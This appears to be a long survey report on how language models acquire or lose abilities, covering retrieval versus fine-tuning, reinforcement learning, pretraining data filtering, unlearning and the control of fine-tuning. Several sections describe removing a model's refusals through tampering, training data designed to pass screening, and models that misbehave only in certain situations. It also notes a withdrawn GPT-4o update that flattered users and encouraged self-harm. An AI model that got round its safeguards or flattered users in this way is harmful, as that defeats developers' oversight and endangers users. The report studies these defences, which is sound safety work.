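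In principle, text could convey even a perceptual skill. A program that recognizes forged signatures is a long list of numbers and arithmetic operations, and a model could work through them one by one. But a small image classifier with a million weights needs at least a million multiplications per image. At ten tokens each, those would take 10 million tokens, ten times what the largest Claude context window holds. Putting the program in a skill file and letting the agent run it is far more practical. The agent as a whole then has the skill, although the language model doesn't. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) similarly includes skill libraries among the places where a system can store abilities outside its weights.

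### How many examples a frozen model needs

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how much stored examples can help a frozen model. Suppose a field has k basic concepts, such as 20 drugs, and a rule determines the result of combining any two. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for 20 drugs, and a retrieval system stores the correct results for n of them.

If a user asks about a stored pair, the system looks up the answer. For any other pair, the model has to infer the answer from the examples it retrieves. Let a be the highest accuracy it can reach on these unseen pairs. Its accuracy over all pairs is then at most

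(n + (N − n) · a) / N

To reach a target accuracy t that is higher than a, the system therefore needs

n ≥ ((t − a) / (1 − a)) · k(k − 1)/2

With k = 20, a = 0.6 and t = 0.9, the fraction is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Three quarters of 190 is 142.5, so the system has to store at least 143 pairs. With 40 drugs, it would need 585 of 780. The requirement depends heavily on a:

| Highest accuracy on unseen pairs (a) | Stored pairs needed for 90% overall, out of 190 |
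|---|---|
| 0% | 171 |
| 60% | 143 |
| 80% | 95 |
| 89% | 18 |
| 90% or more | No minimum |

Once a reaches t, the model can meet the target on unseen pairs alone, and the bound vanishes.

The other half of the theorem is that, with fine-tuning, the number of examples a suitable learner needs depends on how complex the rule is and how accurate the learner has to be, but not on the number of concepts. Suppose the rule is to multiply two numbers, add a secret constant and keep the remainder after dividing by 23. If 4 and 7 give 10, the constant must be 5, because 28 leaves a remainder of 5 and adding 5 makes 10. A learner that knows the form of the rule can therefore work out all the other pairs from this one example.

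But a frozen model that knows the form of the rule could do the same subtraction in its context, which would raise a to nearly 100% and remove the bound. Xu and colleagues say that frozen models do poorly at this kind of arithmetic when the divisor is large, but they don't measure it. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would find the rule, since the "suitable learner" is an idealization. The fine-tuned models in Dai and colleagues' experiments memorized nearly all of their facts but still failed most chaining questions.

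Some fields have no rule to find. If the result for each pair were drawn at random from four possibilities, guesses about pairs the system had not been given would be right 25% of the time, and a retrieval system would need at least 165 pairs to reach 90% accuracy overall. Fine-tuning would do no better, because the known pairs would contain no information about the rest.

As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the cap is therefore an assumption that has to be measured in each field. To measure it, a tester would hold back some pairs, give the frozen model the best available retrieval, instructions and reasoning time, and record its accuracy on them. The tester would also have to vary the number of examples the model sees, since accuracy on unseen pairs may rise with more examples.

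### Whether fine-tuning adds abilities

Fine-tuning can change the computations a model's weights support, but it doesn't always add an ability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning often changed surprisingly little. They trained a small model mainly to count the letter a in strings, then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting a and adding one.

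The model seemed to have lost its old ability to count the letter a. But when Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, it became much better at this again and worse at the new task. They call such a small change on top of an existing ability a "wrapper".

They also tested whether fine-tuning could delete an ability from models that write short stories. They trained models to include plot twists on request, fine-tuned them not to, and then trained them to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen any. In one comparison, 12% of each model's stories contained twists before this last round of training. After 30 steps, the share was 56% for the original model and 31% for the control. The faster relearning suggests that the ability had survived. However, the control reached 81% after 3,000 steps, so fine-tuning could also teach the ability to a model that had never had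 it.

The models were small and the tasks simple, and the results depended on the learning rate. Fine-tuning at one hundredth of the pretraining rate mostly left the old computation in place, while fine-tuning at one tenth sometimes changed it. The wrapper result is best read as an early demonstration that a small change in the model can produce a large change in behavior.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

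Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them to solve new problems or only makes them solve familiar ones more reliably. To find out, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models before and after training many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

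1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, a model will probably fail on its first try but has a 92% chance of succeeding within 256.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 hard school problems it had answered correctly. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more reliable but hadn't taught them new ways to reason.

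By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised the score no matter how many attempts the model was given, which suggests that it added abilities the base model lacked.

One reason for the difference is that common forms of reinforcement learning compare several attempts at the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt fails, all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of containing a success.

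Cai and colleagues fine-tuned models on a teacher's solutions to 20 very hard problems before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can discover alone.

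### New procedures from old parts

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, give stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can teach something new. They first taught a model functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one function to the result of another. It learned to combine pairs it hadn't practiced together and to chain more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect. Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues' result holds only for tasks where the base model already does well.

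Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the best reply so far to Yue and colleagues in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, because they controlled everything the model saw in pretraining. Their model learned to rewrite strings one step at a time. For example, it could replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", which turns "bae" into "bc" and then "a". Reinforcement learning rewarded it only for a well-formed answer that ended in the right symbol.

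During this training, the model began to take valid shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step. It also began solving problems in the two hardest groups within 16 attempts. The pretrained model had solved none of the 32 test problems in those groups, with 1,024 attempts at each.

That comparison overstates the difference in what the models could solve. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and the hard problems were hard because their step-by-step solutions didn't fit. With more space, the pretrained model might have solved some of them. The shortcuts are better evidence that the model acquired a new skill, since its pretraining data contained only single steps.

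Shortcuts also appeared in a larger model, Qwen3-4B, trained to simplify logical circuits. On 7 of 9 circuits, it correctly used a shortcut that its training had neither shown nor required. But Qwen3-4B may have seen similar simplifications in pretraining. The researchers disguised the logical symbols, which makes prior knowledge harder to use but doesn't remove it.

New procedures still depended on what the model had learned before. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning produced hardly any shortcuts when the pretraining data contained few sequences of consecutive simplifying steps, even if the total number of simplifying steps was the same. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning taught models to combine remembered facts with facts in context only if they had already mastered using each kind of fact separately.

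Some apparently conflicting results come from differences in what the models practiced. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practiced mathematical skills separately and usually failed when a problem required two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that practicing separate skills may not be enough, and that practicing combinations improves the separate skills too. Yuan and colleagues' models succeeded after practicing combinations.

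Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had learned to reason forward from the given facts, backward from the goal, or both ways. Reinforcement learning helped models choose and improve strategies they already had, but models with only one strategy didn't improve on problems that needed the other.

### Evidence from late 2026

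Recent studies of mathematics still find that much of the gain from training comes from eliciting skills the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved 23.5% of them in one attempt, 91% within 16 and all within 64. Much of the improvement came from better formatting, although longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning.

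Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested which changes mattered by inserting a trained model's choices into the base model's answers. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of this gain. Adding a single word to the context, by making the base model begin with "Alright", recovered 35%, which is clear evidence of elicitation.

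The other replacements are harder to interpret. The trained model read the whole answer at every step to determine where to change a token, so the small number of changed tokens doesn't mean it learned little. Making the base model favor its own most probable answers didn't reproduce the gain on these problems.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion weights through training. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while its internal representation of arithmetic mistakes barely changed. They could clearly tell how far training had progressed from the model's internal activity at the final answer, but hardly at all from its activity at the reasoning steps. They conclude that the underlying reasoning stayed the same. But they took their first measurement after 200 training steps, so they could have missed earlier changes,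 and they tested only one small model on school arithmetic.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They find that reinforcement learning usually keeps a model close to its starting point and mostly improves its performance on easy problems. Training on hard problems can extend the range of problems it solves, but prolonged training can make it forget easier ones. If a model learns to solve ten problems and forgets ten others, its pass@k score stays the same. Yue and colleagues' overall scores could therefore hide some new abilities, although they found that on one competition the trained model solved almost no problems the base model couldn't.

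### An experiment that can tell the difference

A test for acquisition has to establish what the model could do beforehand, which is easiest with an invented task. The experiment could work like this:

1. Choose a rule at random, so that the model can't have learned it in pretraining.
2. Test the model on each step that the rule requires.
3. Try to elicit the whole skill without revealing the rule, using many attempts, generous length limits and prompts that explain the answer format.
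4. Teach the rule through context or training, then test the model on new cases. Check its working as well as its answers, and count gained and lost problems separately.
5. Repeat the experiment with a different rule. If the answers change to match, the model is using the material it was given.

| Individual steps beforehand | Whole task beforehand | Whole task afterwards | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
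| Succeeds | Succeeds occasionally | Succeeds reliably | Elicitation |
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Acquisition of a new combination |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Acquisition of a new basic ability |

Addiplication in context is a new combination, and so are Abdulsalam and colleagues' shortcuts, although only the shortcuts are stored in the weights.

Repeated failure beforehand can't prove that an ability is absent. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. For skills that researchers can't invent from scratch, such as proving theorems, a better test is to compare how quickly the model learns with how quickly a similar model learns if it never saw the relevant material, like Jain and colleagues' control or a model trained on filtered data. If the first model learns much faster, it probably had some of the ability already.

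## Removing knowledge from a model, and what context restores

Developers can try to prevent misuse by limiting what a model knows or can look up. There are three main kinds of knowledge-access safeguard:

- Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.
- Unlearning changes a finished model so that it loses knowledge it already has.
- Lookup restrictions control which documents, databases and search tools a deployed model can use.

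The first two limit what is in the weights, and the third limits what reaches the context. A model can use both, so a safeguard that covers only one may leave the other unprotected.

### Training without biothreat material

The most detailed public study of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. All had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens, but some trained on data without documents related to biological threats. Any large difference between the models should therefore come from the filtering.

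The filter has two stages:

1. A keyword search flags every document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. A language model compiled the list from about 15,000 research papers. Around 91% of documents pass this stage.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove.

In one test, the keyword search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The keyword list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", which are common in ordinary medical research. The classifier can prevent some of these harmless documents from being removed. Building and running the whole filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

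O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, 8% to 9% of the total. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but added the classifier for the last 50 billion, which included more scientific text. In that last stage it removed about 5% of documents, and the researchers replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science about the same.

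### What the biology questions measure

The main test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. One question asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. The questions serve as a proxy, on the assumption that a model without this knowledge also lacks more dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

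Many of the questions can be answered from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three language models scored 50% to 55% without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this way, which left 868. They also used a second version of the test, which measures which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability after reading the question, without ever showing it the options side by side.

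| Model | Harder multiple-choice questions | Options scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

General ability is the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. Filtering did little or no harm to it. The average was higher with the weak filter, but nearly all of the increase comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so the increase doesn't show that filtering helps.

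The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were scored separately. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept around half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that may come from ordinary biology knowledge, or from skill at ruling out unlikely options. To check whether the filtered models were less used to multiple-choice tests, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice items. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap remained.

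The unfiltered model was fairly weak. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger but had much more training, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The study shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning a subject, but a more capable model might be able to work out more of the missing material from the data that remains.

### Resistance to further training

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train them further, so a safeguard for open-weight models must resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, the kind of material the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 weight updates. These included the papers on which the test questions were based. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as the best earlier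 safeguards.

Those 305 million tokens are still only about 0.06% of what the models had already been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 updates could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to obtain, and they hope filtering will stop people who have little of it. The WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the study, therefore describes the models as resistant to tampering but not robust against it.

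How much a model learns from a given amount of text depends on the form of the text, as the tests of factual recall showed, so 300 million tokens isn't a fixed threshold either. But the slow relearning suggests that the knowledge was missing from the weights and not just hidden.

Filtering probably works best for precise facts that only a small share of documents contain. Other researchers have filtered out toxic and generally harmful text with less success. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of the resulting models, which has 1.7 billion weights, and found it only slightly harder to train to comply with harmful requests than an unfiltered model. They suspect that removing documents doesn't prevent tendencies such as rudeness because these don't depend on particular facts.

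### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether filtered models could use the missing information when it was in their context. They took 1,000 research paper abstracts and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each one. Experts were supposed to be able to answer the questions from memory, while other people were supposed to find them hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

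The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version. On the open-book version, which put the abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Filtering removed the knowledge but left the models able to use a text that supplied it. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because models perform best when they combine knowledge in their weights with information in the context.

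This test measures whether a model can read an answer from an abstract. Suppose the model is given an abstract stating that a soil bacterium grows fastest at 28 °C, and is asked for that temperature. It only has to find the number in a short passage and match it to one of four options. Growing the bacterium in a laboratory would also require choosing a method and noticing and correcting problems, which the test does not measure.

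The test also avoided the usual difficulties of retrieval by giving every model exactly the right passage, with no irrelevant or contradictory text around it. On CL-bench, which uses much longer documents, even the best models failed most tasks despite having the right document in context.

The open-book result is therefore strong evidence that filtering can't stop a model from repeating what a document in its context states, but weak evidence about difficult work. Missing background knowledge might matter more there, because a single abstract can't replace everything the filter removed. The papers used for the further training contain about 150 million tokens, 150 times what a million-token context window holds, so a retrieval system would have to choose the right parts. But larger models usually use their context better than a model with 6.9 billion weights, so they might recover more.

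### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before or during training, and a developer who later finds a problem would have to train the model again. Unlearning is meant to avoid that cost. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, point out that the term covers two different aims:

- Unlearning for privacy removes the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's records. It is exact if nobody could distinguish the result from a model trained without those examples. Approximate methods give up this guarantee to save computation.
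- Unlearning for content control removes a subject, whichever documents the model learned it from.

Some methods reverse ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the unwanted text becomes less probable. Others look for the parts of the network that hold the knowledge and change them. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which trains adapters to make the model's internal activity on harmful text unrelated to what it was before, while keeping its activity on harmless text the same.

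Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering on direct questions. It also helped on the open-book test, where filtering alone had failed. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking did poorly on that test, probably because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from.

Unlearning tends to hide knowledge without removing it, much like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. Further training soon undid circuit breaking, and none of the safeguards in the study, alone or combined, stopped someone who could both retrain a model and give it the relevant text.

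O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers to contain errors, and added the altered versions to the last stage of training. In most tests this didn't lower the filtered models' scores further, and it often raised them. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biological terms, which helped them guess.

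### How a removed concept can return

Even perfect unlearning has a limit, according to Shumailov and colleagues. They illustrate it with a model that knows a few simple features and three animals:

- An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat.
- A cat that is big and striped is a tiger.
- An animal that is big and striped and gallops is a zebra.

Suppose the developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. A user can bring it back by describing a big, striped cat, because the model still knows what those words mean. The developer could remove "big" and "striped" as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras. Shumailov and colleagues call the return of removed knowledge through the context "ununlearning". If θ stands for the original weights and θ⁻ for the weights after removal, it means that for some added text c,

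p(y | x, c; θ⁻) ≈ p(y | x; θ)

The same holds for addiplication. Once the rule is in the context, it makes no difference whether the model never learned it or has lost it.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to screen requests and responses even if their unlearning is exact. They expect screening to be imperfect too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on circumstances that aren't apparent from the request. A user can also learn from a refusal which information is sensitive.

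The argument shows that removed knowledge can return, but not how much will return in practice. A tiger is an easy case because it can be defined in one line using only familiar features. A field such as virology contains thousands of facts, and practical skills that are hard to put into words. The user also has to find the missing material before adding it to the context. The open-book test later confirmed the argument for the simplest case, in which the user already has a passage containing the answer.

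### What the person already has

O'Brien and colleagues make two points that make the open-book result less worrying. The first is that a person who can give a model a search tool could use the tool directly. If the answer is on a page that anyone can find and read, the model adds little.

This applies well to questions like those in the test, which nonexperts should be able to answer from the abstract. It applies less well when the information is spread over many technical sources and the person can't tell which ones are relevant, because a model might then save them months of study. Trials that compare people working with and without a model can measure the difference.

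Second, using information from context can be an advantage in a hosted service. Much sensitive knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both harmful and beneficial applications. A developer could train a model on filtered data, keep the sensitive material in a separate library, and let the model search that library only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. One model could then serve everyone, and the developer could update the library or withdraw access to it without retraining.

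Such a library works only if the developer controls the model's tools, which isn't possible when an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer. Users of a hosted service could still paste in documents they had obtained elsewhere, unless the service also screened their input. Restricting the library would therefore be most useful for material that is hard to find in public. The service would also need a reliable way to decide whom to trust.

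### Anthropic's filter and removable modules

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the company's pretraining data, then trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, prose and programming didn't drop significantly.

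To choose a filter, Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, but it cost too much to run on all the pretraining data. They therefore had a small fine-tuned classifier scan everything and tried using Claude to check what it flagged. This combination slightly raised the harmful-knowledge score instead of lowering it, and the small classifier worked better alone. A possible reason is that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the first comparison. Chen and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning or context could restore.

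A filtered model has one fixed set of knowledge, so a developer who wanted a second version for virologists would have to train it separately. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents an alternative called GRAM, which AE Studio developed with the company. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the network, grouped into one module for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, training updates only the virology module and leaves the general weights frozen. The developer can later delete the module for ordinary users and keep it for trusted ones.

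The researchers tested four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Each subject's module can be on or off, so one round of training produces 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed knowledge about as well as filtering did at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deletion also resisted retraining on a small amount of harmful data about as well as filtering did, whereas an unlearning method did not.

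GRAM limits access to knowledge in the weights, much as a restricted library limits access to knowledge in the context. It could help most with skills that a library can't easily convey, because the module learns from training and not only from text in the prompt. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could complete tasks. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model, and warns that some dangerous abilities may overlap so much with general knowledge that neither filtering nor modules can separate them. A model without its virology module could presumably still read a virology paper in its context, as the filtered models did.

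### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot has applied filtering to one of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in October 2026 as a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as this training progressed. It traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before releasing the weights, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

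Moonshot measured the effect with a test in which an agent tries to exploit known flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |

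The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version with the security material had gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain.

The effect looks small beside the biology results. The next table shows how much of each unfiltered model's lead over guessing the filter removed.

| Filter and test | Without filter | With filter | Guessing | Share of lead removed |
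|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter, options scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 25% | 84% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 25% | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues' filter, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Moonshot's filter, hacking tasks | 90.5% | 81.0% | 0% | 10% |

The models and tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the hacking score probably fell so little for several reasons. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, so the filter couldn't remove what that model had already learned. The agent also receives the program's source code and a hint, which makes the test partly open-book. Most importantly, finding flaws in software draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Most of the features used in hacking are also needed for other programming, just as the tiger shares features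 with the zebra in the earlier example.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot judged the released model to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It wasn't trying to make the model harmless, and it argues that open-weight models help organizations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that few people check.

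Moonshot's comparison covers the model as released. It doesn't show how much of the lost ability users could restore by adding security documents to the context or by training the model further. Moonshot could screen requests and limit fine-tuning on its own service, but it can't do so on other people's computers or recall weights people have already downloaded.

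## Controlling the fine-tuning of models

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by teaching it something new or by stopping it from refusing to share what it already knows. The latter is a form of elicitation. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench*.

Developers and governments can try to limit modification at five points, but not all of these controls survive once anyone can download the weights.

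| Safeguard | While the developer hosts the model | After the weights become public |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights secret | Outsiders can train the model only through the developer's service | Lost for good |
| Vetting customers and their data | Stops some harmful training | Lost, because anyone can train the model elsewhere |
| Testing modified versions | The developer can test each version and withdraw it | The developer can only test likely modifications before release |
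| Training for tamper resistance | Adds a layer of protection | Stays in the weights, but further training can remove it |
| Legal duties on modifiers | Apply | Still apply, but authorities may not know who modified the model |

Data filtering also survives publication, within the limits that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

### Fine-tuning services

When a developer keeps the weights secret, customers can fine-tune the model only on the developer's computers. They can use the fine-tuned model but don't receive a copy. The developer can check who the customers are, screen their data, test the trained model and monitor its use. These controls depend on keeping the weights secure, since a thief could train a stolen copy without any checks. EU law therefore requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

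Screening the data isn't enough because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, an attacker can design training data that passes a service's checks but still makes the model harmful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes reliable detection of such data as an unsolved problem. Testing the trained model helps because it doesn't depend on what the data looks like, but a model can learn to misbehave only in particular situations, which the test may not include. A hosted service can also keep filtering requests and responses after a customer has fine-tuned the model.

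Screening can also block legitimate work. In November 2025, a user reported on the OpenAI community forum that a safety check had stopped a training job on mathematics problems. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are, but legitimate demand for fine-tuning is substantial. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a Microsoft blog post, reports that hundreds of customers have run trillions of tokens through their own fine-tuned versions of these two models.

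OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service in stages ahead of the final cutoff in January 2027. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The notice doesn't describe the closure as a safety measure. The closure removes one way to misuse OpenAI's models, but it may lead customers to fine-tune open-weight models instead, where no provider checks their data.

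### After the weights become public

Casper and colleagues explain why publishing the weights removes most of these controls. A developer can release a filter for harmful requests along with the model, but users can leave it out. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Thousands of open-weight text models are already available in versions fine-tuned to remove their safeguards.

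A developer can delay this loss of control by releasing a model in stages. For example, it could let users run most of the model themselves but keep some layers on its own server while it watches for unexpected uses. However, an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data between the user and the server slows the model down. The developer could also release the model in encrypted form, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

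After a model is published, researchers can try to trace modified copies of it. Some methods hide an identifying mark in the weights, and others use statistical tests to judge whether one model descends from another. These methods could help a hosting site find and remove harmful versions, but they can't prevent anyone from making them.

### Training for tamper resistance

Tamper-resistant training tries to build a safeguard into the weights that later fine-tuning can't easily remove. One approach simulates attacks during training. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimize

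L(ordinary tasks; θ) + λ · L(safe behavior; A(θ))

Here A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The training program attacks a copy of the model, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage. But a real attacker may do something the simulation didn't include.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tampered with each model in nine ways, usually trying 40 settings for each. They scored its responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly it complied. They counted only tampered versions that kept at least 90% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies with everything but has lost its abilities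 is less of a threat.

Every model reached a score above 0.74 with at least one kind of tampering. TAR, a method that trains against simulated attacks, did best among the hardened versions. It lowered the highest score by 0.12, but the model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to follow the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

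Some defenses did better against a deliberately weak attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful and training was short. Hossain and colleagues tuned a method called Booster, which then cut Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Full-strength attacks raised the scores of all the tuned models to at least 0.82. Tamper resistance might therefore be more useful in a hosted service, where a few harmful examples slip past screening, than in an open-weight model, where the attacker controls all the data.

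The main criticism of this research is that developers often test their own defenses too gently. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test the defenses, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. One step can cover several examples, so the gap is smaller than it appears, but outside tests have repeatedly overturned developers' claims.

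A defense that survives thousands of fine-tuning steps may still not deter attackers. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack that long might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they say it is unclear how much the need for good training data would hold attackers back.

Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards that make a model refuse, mostly on models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Their preliminary tests of models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results. The findings don't apply to models that never learned the harmful material, since an attacker would have to teach them that material as well as stop them from refusing.

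### OpenAI's worst-case study

A developer that can't prevent people from modifying a model after release can at least estimate beforehand how dangerous a modified version would be. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

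The researchers trained a version of the model that almost never refused. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing. OpenAI didn't release any of them. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with human experts and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
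|---|---|---|
| Effect of the training | Substantial improvement on many tests | Little or no improvement |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not tested |

In separate biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the trained model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

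Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this threshold, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss models were also below it. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but wouldn't significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

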